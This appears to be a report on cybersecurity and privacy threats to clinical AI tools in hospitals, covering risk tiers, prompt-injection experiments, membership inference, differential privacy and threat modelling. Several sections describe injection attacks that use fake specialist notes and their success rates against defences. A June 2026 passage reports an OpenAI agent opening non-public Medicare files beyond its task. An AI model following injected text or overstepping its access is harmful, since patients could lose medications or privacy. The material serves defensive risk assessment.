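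HSCC's controls build up with the level of risk, so each row below includes the ones above it.

| Risk | Kind of agent | Added controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Administrative, no patient data | A log of actions, a fixed set of tools, periodic review |
| Medium | Operational, limited patient data | Human authorisation to change records, quarterly review of access |
| High | Close to clinical work, with patient data | A human involved in clinical actions, real-time monitoring for odd behaviour, yearly attack testing |
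| Critical | Direct effect on patients | Human approval of each consequential action, continuous monitoring, a formal threat model, practice in stopping the agent |

Consequential actions include changing a record, submitting an order, altering a treatment plan, messaging a patient, billing and anything else that is hard to reverse. Opening records beyond the immediate clinical context also counts, because an agent can breach privacy without changing anything. HSCC wants staff to be able to stop an agent partway through a sequence of actions and hold the remaining ones for review. Simply switching the agent off could leave a patient with a cancelled prescription and no replacement.

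For agents in the high-risk tier, the guide's main text calls for human approval of "categories of consequential actions", with a log entry for each action. If a hospital reads that as letting a doctor approve all routine medication updates in advance, the deletion of the blood thinner could go through without anyone checking it. The clinic's agent belongs in the critical tier because it writes to a list that doctors rely on for treatment.

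### Filtering and marking the text

HSCC requires input filtering and separation of instructions from data. Both are worth having, but the best evidence here suggests that the usual versions work poorly against text that sounds like a clinician wrote it.

Sakib and colleagues tested eight attacks on two research systems in which several language models take clinical roles and discuss a case but cannot place orders. They used 591 questions from US medical licensing exams and added one hostile passage to each record. Two of the attacks gave the model instructions, and the other six used persuasion, such as a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists. They counted an attack as successful if a system that had answered correctly switched to the attacker's choice.

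Group discussion did not reliably protect against attacks. With Llama-3.3, attacks succeeded 60.9 percent of the time against the MDAgents group and 52.2 percent against a single model. Every member of the group reads the same hostile passage, so most tend to make the same mistake. The table shows MDAgents' results with different defences.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3.8 (%) | Attack success, Llama-3.3 (%) | Correct without attack, Llama-3.3 (%) |
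|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 60.9 | 81.4 |
| Warning in the instructions | 18.7 | 61.1 | 78.8 |
| Markers around the record | 27.8 | 62.0 | 80.2 |
| Filter that removes suspicious text | 15.0 | 23.9 | 80.4 |
| Model trained to resist injection | Not tested | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| Check of judgments against findings | 3.7 | 7.4 | 81.2 |

Markers did not help, as one would expect if they are just more text. The specially trained model barely reduced the attacks and answered far fewer ordinary questions correctly. The filter did better, but it looks for instructions, and it flagged none of MPIB's documents when the researchers tested it on them. Two other filters block the whole record when they detect a possible attack, so a false alarm would leave a patient's letter without a summary.

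Stronger wording can even increase harm. In MPIB, telling Llama-3.1 8B to put its standing instructions above retrieved documents raised its rate of moderate or worse harm from those documents from 57.8 to 75.0 percent. The same instruction helped several other models.

### Checking the claims instead

The last row of the table is a defence that Sakib and colleagues designed themselves. It checks the clinical judgments in the record instead of looking for hostile text. After the system answers, a small model classifies each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. A second step checks whether any judgment supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If so, a checker compares every judgment with the findings and with general medical knowledge. The software then deletes the judgments that fail this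 comparison, and the system answers again.

The idea came from a test in which the researchers took a model that had followed a hostile passage and asked it separately whether the patient's findings supported that passage. It rejected the passage 84 to 89 percent of the time. The sorting step keeps the passage from serving as evidence for itself. Without that step, the fake specialist note succeeded in 33 to 40 percent of cases instead of 10 percent. The same problem may explain why a second model helped little in the oncology study. Clusmann and colleagues had it check the first model for malicious content, but it examined the same altered image, and the attacks still worked for three of the four models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an instruction to behave ethically reduced the attacks' success rate from 64.8 to 27.8 percent.

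The check is cheap, at about $2 per 1,000 records, but an attacker who could see the system's answer and rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27 to 35 percent of cases. The check also deletes true information that the checker cannot confirm. On the hardest set of questions, adding a correct note raised accuracy from 37 to 83 percent, but with the defence on it reached only 52 percent. This loss could be serious in practice, because a specialist's letter is most valuable when it contains something that a general model doesn't know.

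The defence treats all findings as true, so it would not catch a false laboratory value. It tests whether a decision has support, and the experiments used exam questions and short benchmark cases, so it is unknown whether the defence would detect that a summary had left out a blood thinner.

### Limiting what the model can do

Least privilege means giving a system only the access it needs for its job. It is the most dependable of these measures because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. If the clinic's summariser cannot change the medication list, no wording in a letter can make it do so. HSCC adds that an agent must not be able to expand its own permissions or rewrite its own instructions, and that it should have its own account so that the log shows which actions it took.

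Useful agents need some dangerous permissions, however. A hostile message could make an agent that renews prescriptions renew the wrong one without exceeding its permissions. Narrower tools reduce the damage. For example, conventional software could restrict the agent to renewing drugs that the patient already takes, at the current dose. Least privilege also doesn't stop hidden text from corrupting the original summary, because writing a wrong paragraph requires no extra permissions.

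### Review by busy clinicians

Human approval is the last control in most of these plans, but the attack studies provide little evidence of how well it works. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that no clinicians oversaw the model in their experiments, and the other studies also measured the model's output, not how a doctor would have acted on it. HSCC mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but gives no figures for it.

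Doctors would easily stop some attacks. Most doctors would surely question a recommendation of thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, although a patient using a chatbot alone might not. An omission is much harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to question. A cardiologist can notice that a blood thinner is missing from a summary only if she already knows about it or compares the summary with the record.

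Workload is the other problem. Suppose an agent asks a doctor to approve 80 actions a day. Checking them properly, at two minutes each, would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, so she is more likely to spend 15 seconds on each and finish in 20 minutes. If one request in 2,000 is hostile, she will see one about every 25 working days, and few people would still be reading closely after approving nearly 2,000 harmless requests.

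Hospitals can make the check easier by asking for fewer approvals and showing the evidence next to each request. A request to delete a drug should show the sentence that prompted it and who sent the document. Conventional software could copy the current medication list straight from the pharmacy record and display it beside the model's summary. The letter could still distort the rest of the summary, but the blood thinner would be on the screen when the cardiologist planned the procedure.

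## What can a clinical model reveal about the patients it learned from?

A clinical model can give correct answers and still reveal private facts about the patients whose records it was trained on. In most experiments on medical models, the leak is small on average. But it can be nearly complete for a few patients, often those from groups that are rare in the training data.

| Leak | What the attacker learns | Where the information comes from |
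|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a known person's data was in the training set | The model's confidence |
| Model inversion | A feature of a patient that the attacker did not know | The model's answers to many guesses |
| Verbatim memorisation | Passages from the training text | The parameters of a language model |
| Disclosure from the prompt | A record that the tool is using at the moment | The text in front of the model |

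Some leaks expose patient data from the model's prompt rather than from its training. If a letter containing malicious instructions makes an agent send a patient's chart to the wrong address, the chart came from the record system, so the remedy is to limit what the agent can open and send. Staff can also leak a chart by pasting it into a public chatbot. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) tells hospitals to ban this for unapproved tools and, where feasible, to block it with software. The other leaks come from what the model learned in training, so access controls on the original records do not stop them.

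### When membership is itself a secret

Knowing that someone was in a model's training set reveals little if the developer used every patient of a large general hospital. If the developer used only patients of an HIV clinic, it reveals that the person attended the clinic and very probably has HIV. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) give the real example of a published model, trained only on cancer patients, that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work.

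For membership inference, the attacker must already have some of the person's data, such as an X-ray or blood results, which an insurer might have. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, concede that an ordinary data breach is often a simpler way to get sensitive information. But membership inference requires no breach, because the attacker can pose as a normal user and ask for a prediction.

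The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. Models can also be confident about other X-rays that are easy to read, so the attacker compares the model with others. If a hospital's model gives a 97 percent probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia, and similar models that weren't trained on the image give only 75 percent, the hospital's model probably trained on it. Eniolade describes the original 2017 version of the attack, in which the attacker trains the comparison models on data they control.

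### Why the average is misleading

In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, an openly available model that answers questions about health records. They used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training set and 10,000 from outside it. A true positive is a training pair that the attack correctly identifies, and a false positive is an outside pair that it mistakes for training data.

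| Attack | True positives when false positives are 1% | True positives when false positives are 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording of the training item | 1.46% | 13.34% |
| Reworded version | 1.59% | 13.32% |
| Random guessing | 1% | 10% |

The exact-wording attack is close to useless. If 100 of 10,000 people were in the training set, an attacker using it would correctly identify one or two of them and wrongly identify 99 others. The attacker would also need to see the probability the model gives to each word, which many commercial tools hide.

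Knolle and colleagues show why a result like this should not reassure every patient. They trained 200 models on random halves of each of seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, heart tracings and emergency records. For each record, they used a measure called the AUC to compare the models that had trained on it with those that had not. The AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is certainty. The overall AUC was close to 0.5 on every dataset, but a small group of patients had scores near 1.

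If an attack does no better than chance for 9,990 patients but is perfect for ten, its average AUC is 0.5005. Someone who saw only that average would not suspect that ten patients were fully exposed.

Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin photographs, the share of people with an AUC of at least 0.95 was zero for a small network, then 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for two versions of a much bigger one. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so the researchers counted each photograph as a separate person. The bigger networks were also better at diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues argue that some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because a model has to learn from unusual patients individually to recognise the next one.

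Unusual patients are also the most exposed. Among the 1 percent of emergency records that were easiest to identify, patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, were 126 percent more common than in the whole dataset, and Black patients were 31 percent more common. Among the mammograms that were easiest to identify, those with findings suspicious for cancer were nearly 13 times as common as expected, although the models had only learned to grade breast density.

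These scores describe what a well-equipped attacker could do. The researchers also tested a simpler attack, using one ready-made comparison model against two public chest X-ray models, and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may have succeeded partly by telling the hospitals apart, which a real attacker could also do. Some emergency patients remained identifiable even when the attacker knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

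### Inference and memory

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers to work out something they don't know about a patient. The right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, depends partly on a patient's genes. Someone who knows a patient's age, weight and dose could enter each possible genetic variant into a dosing model and see which one yields that dose. But this could work equally well on a patient who was never in the training data, because the model has learned how genes relate to warfarin dose in general. The patient loses some privacy either way, but the developer has reason to change how the model is trained only if the information leaks from the training data.

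*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis to illustrate the difference between generalization and memorization. A model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's record, including the tuberculosis diagnosis, was in the training set.

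Researchers tested a model that continues a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes. They flagged a patient when more than 30 percent of the continuations contained a sensitive diagnosis. When they gave the model only a patient's age, they got no flags. When they gave it the first 50 codes, with any direct mention of the condition removed, they got 202 flags for mental illness, 72 percent of them correct. Many of these were probably sound inferences. In one case, the model predicted HIV after a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a history of falls. The researchers treated that prediction as suspicious, although heavy drinking does cause falls.

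Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, separated memory from inference more cleanly. They trained a similar model on 228,508 patients and added a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. Medical knowledge can't predict a random label, so any success above chance must come from memory. The AUC for predicting the label was 0.549 for patients in the training set and 0.500 for others. A model deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients scored 1.000, so the test can detect strong memorisation.

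They also gave the main model just enough of a record to single out one patient and checked whether it then mentioned that patient's depression. At its best stage of training, the model did so in 16.4 percent of attempts for patients in its training data and 16.8 percent for patients outside it. These results are reassuring about this small model, but they too are averages.

### Word-for-word recall

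Language models can repeat parts of their training text. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 models to diagnose disease from 10,000 inpatient records of a Connecticut health system. They left the patients' identifiers in to measure the leak. Across 10,000 outputs, one model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. A hospital would not want to release that model, even though some of the ages could be correct by chance and some of the names may be doctors'.

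A medical version of Llama 3 reproduced training data much more often when given a longer prompt. With a prompt of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), it reproduced a run of at least 30 tokens from the training data 4.6 percent of the time. With 500 tokens, it did so 30.5 percent of the time. The rate with 500 tokens was already 8.8 percent before fine-tuning, presumably because notes contain so much standard wording. An outsider rarely has 500 tokens of someone's chart, and one who does already knows a good deal about the patient.

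Removing identifiers before training would help, but it would not be enough. In 200 outputs that overlapped with the records, reviewers found 30 identifiers that the automatic detection tool had missed. They also found 98 details that are sensitive without being formal identifiers, such as drug use or a death in the family. Stopping training early is only a partial remedy, because memorisation rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

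A clinical model can leak patient details without an attacker. In a scenario from Tonekaboni and colleagues' 2026 paper, a doctor writing a discharge note accepts an automatic suggestion for the follow-up appointment. The suggestion contains another patient's name and telephone number, which the model memorised from an old discharge summary, so those details are now in the wrong patient's chart.

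### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a calculation. For a clinical model, the calculation is the training procedure, M, which includes some randomness. D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one patient's data, and S is any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

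Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Knolle and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of records.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. An attacker looks at the finished model and decides whether a patient was in the training set. Let S be all the models that would make the attacker answer "yes". If the patient was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

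true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1 percent can correctly identify at most about 2.7 percent of the people in the training set. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate when false positives are 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 5 | No useful limit (the formula gives 148%) |

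The attack on Llemr achieved 1.46 percent, which is below the limit for ε = 1, but this doesn't make Llemr differentially private. Nemecek and colleagues tested two simple attacks and averaged the results over thousands of items. Differential privacy limits every attack on every patient, including attacks that nobody has invented yet and the most unusual patient.

To get this guarantee, developers usually limit how much any one record can change the model's parameters at each training step, then add enough random noise to hide what remains of its effect. Buyers should ask whether the guarantee applies to each record or each patient, because many developers protect each record, and a patient may have many. In the simplest case, where δ is zero, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record weakens to ε = 5 for a patient with five X-rays. Knolle and colleagues used a mammogram dataset with more than 18 images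 per woman. They found that at ε = 1 per record, some patients were easier to identify than the record-level limit allows, and they recommend protecting each patient as a whole.

### The cost in accuracy

Adding noise to protect privacy makes it harder for a model to learn, but how much harder varies widely between studies. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023), a study of a large clinical imaging dataset, found lower but still excellent diagnostic accuracy, and largely no added discrimination by age, sex or other illnesses. A later review, *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (2025), reports that performance can hold up in well-structured imaging tasks, but that strict privacy often causes severe losses, especially with complex or underrepresented kinds of data. It also reports that these losses fall unevenly on demographic groups, though most of the studies it covers did not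 check for such differences.

The effect of privacy protection on accuracy can vary widely between models. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) reproduces tests on Adult, a standard non-medical dataset, with the very strict privacy setting of ε = 0.1. A neural network's accuracy barely changed, from 84.1 to 84.0 percent, while a simpler model's fell from 83.8 to 62.6 percent.

Small groups have the most to lose. The same paper gives a theoretical lower limit on the unfairness to a minority group, proportional to 1/(ε√(np)), where n is the number of people in the data and p is the group's share. By this formula, the limit for a group that makes up 1 percent of the data is about seven times the limit for a group that makes up half. The limit is higher for smaller groups because a model can average out noise over thousands of similar patients but not over 20. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy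 Trade-offs* (2026) used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, and found that the models' performance fell by up to 49 percent for one underrepresented group. At ε = 3 and ε = 5, that group also failed to get adequate privacy in nearly every set-up, while other groups stayed protected.

Developers face a trade-off between privacy and accuracy for patients with rare conditions, who are often the easiest to identify and are also the most likely to get worse answers from a differentially private model. A developer should therefore publish the model's accuracy for each patient group at the chosen ε. If the model will never leave one hospital, strict access controls may protect these patients with less harm to their care.

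### Updates from federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals share model changes that depend on their patients' records. The coordinator may be able to reconstruct records from these changes, an attack called gradient inversion. It starts with a guess, such as an image of random noise, and calculates the model change that the guess would produce. It then adjusts the guess to bring that change closer to the one the hospital sent, and repeats this thousands of times. If the attack works, the guess comes to resemble the patient's scan.

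Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that early demonstrations relied on simple models and convenient training conditions. They tested modern image models against a coordinator who follows the rules but tries to reconstruct the training images from the updates, and concluded that reconstruction is improbable even when a hospital computes an update from a single image. Their conclusion doesn't cover a coordinator who tampers with the model, one who already has a good idea of what the images look like, or data other than images. Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a federated-learning company, so independent confirmation would be useful. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites attacks that recover large batches, build up information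 over several rounds or expose text.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two health providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the shared model parameters might expose personal data, and the providers did not extend the project.

Where patient data is involved, HSCC wants hospitals to use either differential privacy or secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the coordinator see only the combined update. But secure aggregation also prevents the coordinator from checking each hospital's update for signs of poisoning, and it does not protect the finished model against membership inference.

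### Synthetic patients

Some hospitals share synthetic data, artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. Although these records look anonymous because their patients are invented, the model may produce a near copy of a real record if it has memorised a patient with a rare combination of age, diagnosis and treatment. An attacker who knows part of that combination from a news story or social media could recognise the person and read the rest of the record.

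Even without access to a generative model, an attacker can try to find out whether it was trained on a particular person's data. *Community benchmarking of generative models for privacy-preserving synthetic bulk RNA-seq data generation*, a study of artificial gene-activity data, describes membership attacks that use only the released synthetic dataset. The simplest kind measures how close a real person's record is to the synthetic ones, since an unusually close match suggests that the model was trained on that person's data.

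HSCC recommends testing synthetic data for membership inference and linkage before anyone uses it outside the hospital that made it. *A case study comparing anonymized and synthetic health insurance claims data* scores attacks by subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate. An attack with a 60 percent true-positive rate and a 50 percent false-positive rate scores 0.1, and so does one with a 10 percent true-positive rate and no false positives. The second is far worse for patients because the attacker is right about everyone they name. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which would distinguish the two attacks.

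### Deleting a record

If a patient withdraws consent, a hospital can delete the record from its database and from the training set, but this doesn't change a model already trained on it. During training, the record slightly changed a great many parameters, and every later adjustment built on those changes, so there is no single place in the model to remove it from. The sure method is to retrain the model without the record, which is expensive for a large model and impossible for a hospital that doesn't have the rest of the data. Other organisations would also need to replace any copies or adapted versions they hold.

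Further training on other material does not reliably remove what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues took a medical language model that had memorised passages from clinical guidelines and fine-tuned it on exam questions. Of the memorised passages they found, the model could reproduce 62 to 87 percent both before and after fine-tuning, depending on the length of the prompt. These texts were public, but there is no obvious reason why further training would remove patients' notes faster. Developers have also proposed faster methods of "machine unlearning". A hospital that is offered one of these methods should ask for membership tests on the deleted patients before and after it is applied.

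HSCC advises hospitals that train models together to agree in advance on withdrawal and deletion. It also advises keeping the training data of clinical models for at least as long as a patient could sue for malpractice, so that investigators can examine it. A hospital may struggle to follow that advice and also honour a patient's request for deletion. Differential privacy reduces the problem, since a model that barely depends on any one patient's data contains little of that patient's influence to remove.

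### Copying the model

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records the answers and trains a substitute on them. The attacker steals the vendor's product, or a fair imitation of it, rather than the patients' records. Knolle and colleagues note that an untrusted user may be able to extract a model just by observing its predictions.

Patients can still be harmed, because the attacker can practise attacks on a copy of the model, much as researchers used substitute models to prepare altered scans. The vendor can watch for unusual queries from a customer, but it cannot see what happens on the attacker's own computer. The attacker can rewrite a letter containing malicious instructions until the copy follows the instructions, then send the hospital only the version that worked, though that version may still fail on the original model. Limits on requests and less detailed confidence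 scores slow copying and make membership inference harder.

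## Which threats should a hospital deal with first?

A hospital should deal first with ransomware, data theft and the software flaws that let criminals in, because these already disrupt patient care. Attacks on clinical models come next, ranked largely by what each tool has permission to do. Attacks in which someone tests a malicious letter on a copy of the model before sending it have so far been seen only in research.

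### Experiments and recorded events

The published attacks on clinical models are experiments, and the scenarios in the governance guide from the Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC) are hypothetical. No confirmed attack on a clinical AI tool in routine use appears to be on public record.

High success rates in the laboratory don't change this, because they measure how often an attack works once somebody tries it. The risk to a hospital also depends on how often anybody tries. If a hostile letter works 60 percent of the time, but only one clinic in 10,000 receives one in a given year, a clinic's yearly risk is 0.006 percent. Phishing is a far greater danger if the same clinic gets 100 phishing emails a year and each has a 1 percent chance of fooling someone, because the chance that at least one succeeds is then 63 percent.

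Attacks on models may also be happening without anyone noticing. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, but someone who corrupts a summary has reason to stay quiet, and the result looks like an ordinary software mistake. Many hospitals also don't look closely for such attacks. *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools as shadow AI leads to breaches* (Geller, 2026) describes a report by the security company DNSFilter, which found that health care firms rely on AI systems they don't carefully monitor and do too little to make sure the tools work properly. DNSFilter has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible. "Shadow AI" means tools that staff use without approval, and a hospital that doesn't know about a tool can hardly investigate an attack on it.

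HSCC's template for quarterly reports to a hospital's board has a space for attempted prompt injection, data poisoning and similar activity. A hospital that writes "none" there may have had no attacks or may be unable to detect them.

The lack of public cases is still weak evidence that such attacks are not common. Suppose hospitals recognised and disclosed one attack in every 100. If there had been 1,000 attacks, at least one would almost certainly have become public. If there had been 50, there would be a 60 percent chance of no public case. So the lack of cases is evidence against widespread attacks, but a few dozen could have happened without anyone identifying them.

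### What criminals already do to hospitals

By contrast, the FBI counted 460 reported ransomware attacks on the US health sector in 2025, nearly nine a week. John Riggi, the national cybersecurity adviser of the American Hospital Association (AHA), cites the count in Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*. Critical manufacturing, the next most attacked sector, had 355. The figures cover the whole health sector, not only hospitals, and leave out unreported attacks.

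WBUR's *When ransomware hijacks your health care* (2024) describes an attack on Ascension, a network of about 140 hospitals. On the morning of 8 May 2024, an intensive care nurse in Wichita noticed that patients couldn't order breakfast. During the day the charting system stopped working, and so did the buttons that call staff to a cardiac arrest. Across the network, clinicians lost access to patient records and ambulances went to other hospitals. The nurse's unit kept a box of paper forms for outages, enough to last two to four hours.

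Patients at other hospitals can suffer too. Riggi uses "ransomware blast radius" to describe the strain on neighbouring hospitals when they take in diverted patients, some of whom have travelled further for stroke or heart attack treatment. A ransomware attack would also disable most clinical AI. A sepsis model, for example, can't work without its feed of vital signs, even if the hospital has hardened it against every attack in the literature.

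Attackers can steal data without disrupting care. Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC TLP White Vulnerability Bulletin* (2025) warned of a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a business software package, that let attackers run their own code without logging in. The ransomware group Cl0p had already used the flaw to steal data from several companies and extort them.

### The Java flaw of November 2026

CHAI's work group is mainly concerned with AI-assisted attacks. The FBI's total of 460 does not show how many attackers used AI, and a hospital may be unable to tell whether its own attacker did. A flaw in Java, a programming language used in much hospital software, provides better evidence of what AI can do.

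The security company Calif published the flaw on 17 November 2026. In some circumstances, an attacker could use it to take control of a server without logging in. The Vanguard USA's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Java Flaw* (2026) reports that, according to Calif, one of its researchers found the flaw in an hour with the help of AI and built a working attack in two more. The AI cost less than $200. These are the company's own figures, and a less skilled criminal might take much longer, but few hospitals can test and install a patch in three hours.

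The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called for immediate patching the same day. Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) reports that hospital teams searched their networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for the flaw. Riggi said the aim was to "patch before they hack". CISA warned that a software inventory may not separately list copies of Java inside other companies' products, so a hospital could patch everything on its list and still be exposed. It advised organisations to start with internet-facing systems.

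The AHA knew of no effect on hospital operations beyond the work of responding. *How Java4shell Cybersecurity Bug Threatens Organizations* (Silverman, 2026) reports that researchers had confirmed no real-world attacks using the flaw by 18 November. It adds that not every organisation with Java was exposed, because an attack depends on the version of Java, the processor and whether a program passes outside data to the faulty component. The episode is therefore evidence that a skilled team can now prepare an attack quickly, but not that any hospital was harmed.

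Calif said the flaw is hard to turn into a weapon but could linger for five to ten years, according to Engadget's *AI found a hole in Java, and it starts with 'AAAAAAAA...'*. It is likely to linger in hospitals. Months earlier, Glynn Stanton, the security chief of Yale New Haven Health, told Becker's Hospital Review that health care depends on old platforms that will never be patched. He recommended practising recovery and dividing the network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest.

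### A new kind of threat, or a faster one?

Healthcare Dive quotes CHAI as saying that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models "fundamentally changed" the threat to health care. John Flores, security chief of the University of Texas Medical Branch and a member of CHAI's leadership council, agrees. But Scott Dresen, security chief of Corewell Health in Michigan, told Becker's Hospital Review that models like Mythos introduce no entirely new risks. He said they shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and let less skilled people carry out sophisticated attacks.

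The Java flaw fits Dresen's description. It was a memory error, an old type of bug, and an ordinary patch fixed it. But a large enough increase in attackers' speed can have much the same effect as a new threat. Suppose a hospital takes 14 days to install a patch. If attackers need 30 days to build an attack after a flaw becomes public, the hospital is never exposed. If they need one day, it is exposed for 13 days every time, even though neither the attack nor the patch is a new kind.

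The disagreement has less effect on what a hospital should do. Dresen's plan assumes the new capabilities will become widely available, and it aims to withstand and recover from fast, automated attacks as well as prevent them. Someone who thought the threat was entirely new would probably recommend a similar plan.

Hospitals were already behind before the Java flaw. The share of known risks they dealt with fell from 23 to 6 percent, according to the vendor Fortified Health Security, but they may not have done less work. If they fixed the same number in both periods, the list of known risks must have grown almost fourfold, as one would expect if AI is finding flaws faster than people can repair them. Oracle's November update alone covered 652 flaws across its products, though no hospital would use every product.

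Frequent, rapid patching makes systems less stable, warned an engineer at the security company Surfshark quoted in The Korea Times' *Governments warn Java flaw leaves computer systems open to hackers* (2026). In a hospital, a failed update could do some of the same damage as an attack. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia is arranging same-day patching with its operational staff, and the chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland expects to need fully automated testing because updates may become nightly.

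Clinical AI tools don't have to slow patching down. HSCC says a hospital's AI committee needs to review updates that could change a model's answers, such as retraining, but can delegate approval of routine patches for the software around the model. A hospital should therefore be able to patch the Java software that a sepsis model runs on without waiting for a committee meeting.

### An agent with no attacker behind it

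In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No human attacker was behind it. A hospital that starts its threat model by listing who would want to attack, and why, could miss a case like this, because it can happen without anyone intending it.

An organisation that runs a portal can use mostly familiar countermeasures. It needs to limit who can open each file and watch for unusual access, whether by a thief or by a program that has gone beyond its task. For a hospital that runs its own agents, the case is a warning about what those agents are permitted to do. HSCC lists unauthorised action by an agent as a category of AI incident. Its hypothetical example is an agent that handles insurance approvals and changes the hospital's list of approved drugs without permission.

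One case is not enough to tell how often agents overstep, but it did happen on a health system's computers. No one can yet point to a similar real-world case of a poisoned radiology model.

### Two catalogues of attacks

A hospital has to identify threats before it can rank them, and two public catalogues help. MITRE ATLAS, from the US research nonprofit MITRE, describes techniques for attacking AI systems of all kinds. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, lists the ten main risks in applications that use language models. A team can go through either catalogue and ask whether, and how, each attack or risk could affect the tool it is assessing.

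HSCC's guide helps with this by giving a health care example for each OWASP risk. A clinic worried about hostile letters might not have considered "insecure output handling", in which a model's answer goes unchecked into another system, such as the one for ordering drugs. It might also have missed "unbounded consumption", in which someone floods a tool with requests until it stops working or runs up a huge bill. For an image classifier, ATLAS is a better guide than OWASP's list, because ATLAS includes evasion and OWASP's list covers only language models.

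Neither catalogue gives probabilities. An entry shows that an attack is possible or that someone has carried one out. Estimating how often it happens would require knowing how many such tools are in use and how many of them attackers have targeted, and no one has reliable counts of either for clinical AI. The likelihood would also vary between hospitals. A summariser that reads only notes by the hospital's own doctors is much harder to reach with a hostile letter than one that reads faxes from strangers, even if both use the same model. The first risk on OWASP's list isn't necessarily the most likely one in a particular clinic.

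HSCC's threat model template, which draws on ATLAS, lists eight threats, and the hospital rates the likelihood and impact of each as low, medium or high. The hospital then adds an overall risk score, its controls and the risk that remains once they are in place. Five of the threats have ATLAS reference numbers. Direct injection, indirect injection and excessive agency do not, but that doesn't make them less important.

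### A worked threat model

The hypothetical cardiology clinic now has a language model that summarises referrals and also drafts orders for drugs and tests, which a cardiologist must sign. The template starts with a description of the system:

- **Inputs:** letters, faxes and portal messages from outside, plus the patient's record.
- **Processing:** a general model from one company, which a second company has adapted and hosts.
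- **Outputs:** a summary for the cardiologist and draft orders in the ordering system.
- **Outside dependencies:** both companies, the hosting service and the connection to the health record.

HSCC's template has no columns for the access an attacker needs or how hard the attack is to detect, so the table below adds them. It also uses a scale of 1 to 5 instead of three levels, to reduce ties. The score is likelihood times harm times difficulty of detection. Access is not a separate factor because it already affects likelihood. Hospitals may know this kind of calculation from failure mode and effects analysis, a safety method that HSCC also recommends for AI.

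All the numbers are illustrative. They are judgements about an imaginary clinic, not measurements.

| Threat | Access needed | Likelihood | Harm | Difficulty of detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | Low: send the clinic a document | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Excessive agency | None: the tool can overstep by itself | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| Supplier compromise | High: break into one of the companies behind the tool | 3 | 5 | 3 | 45 |
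| Poisoning | Varies: anyone can publish web text, but few can reach the fine-tuning data | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Privacy leakage | Medium: an account, or none if the leak is accidental | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |

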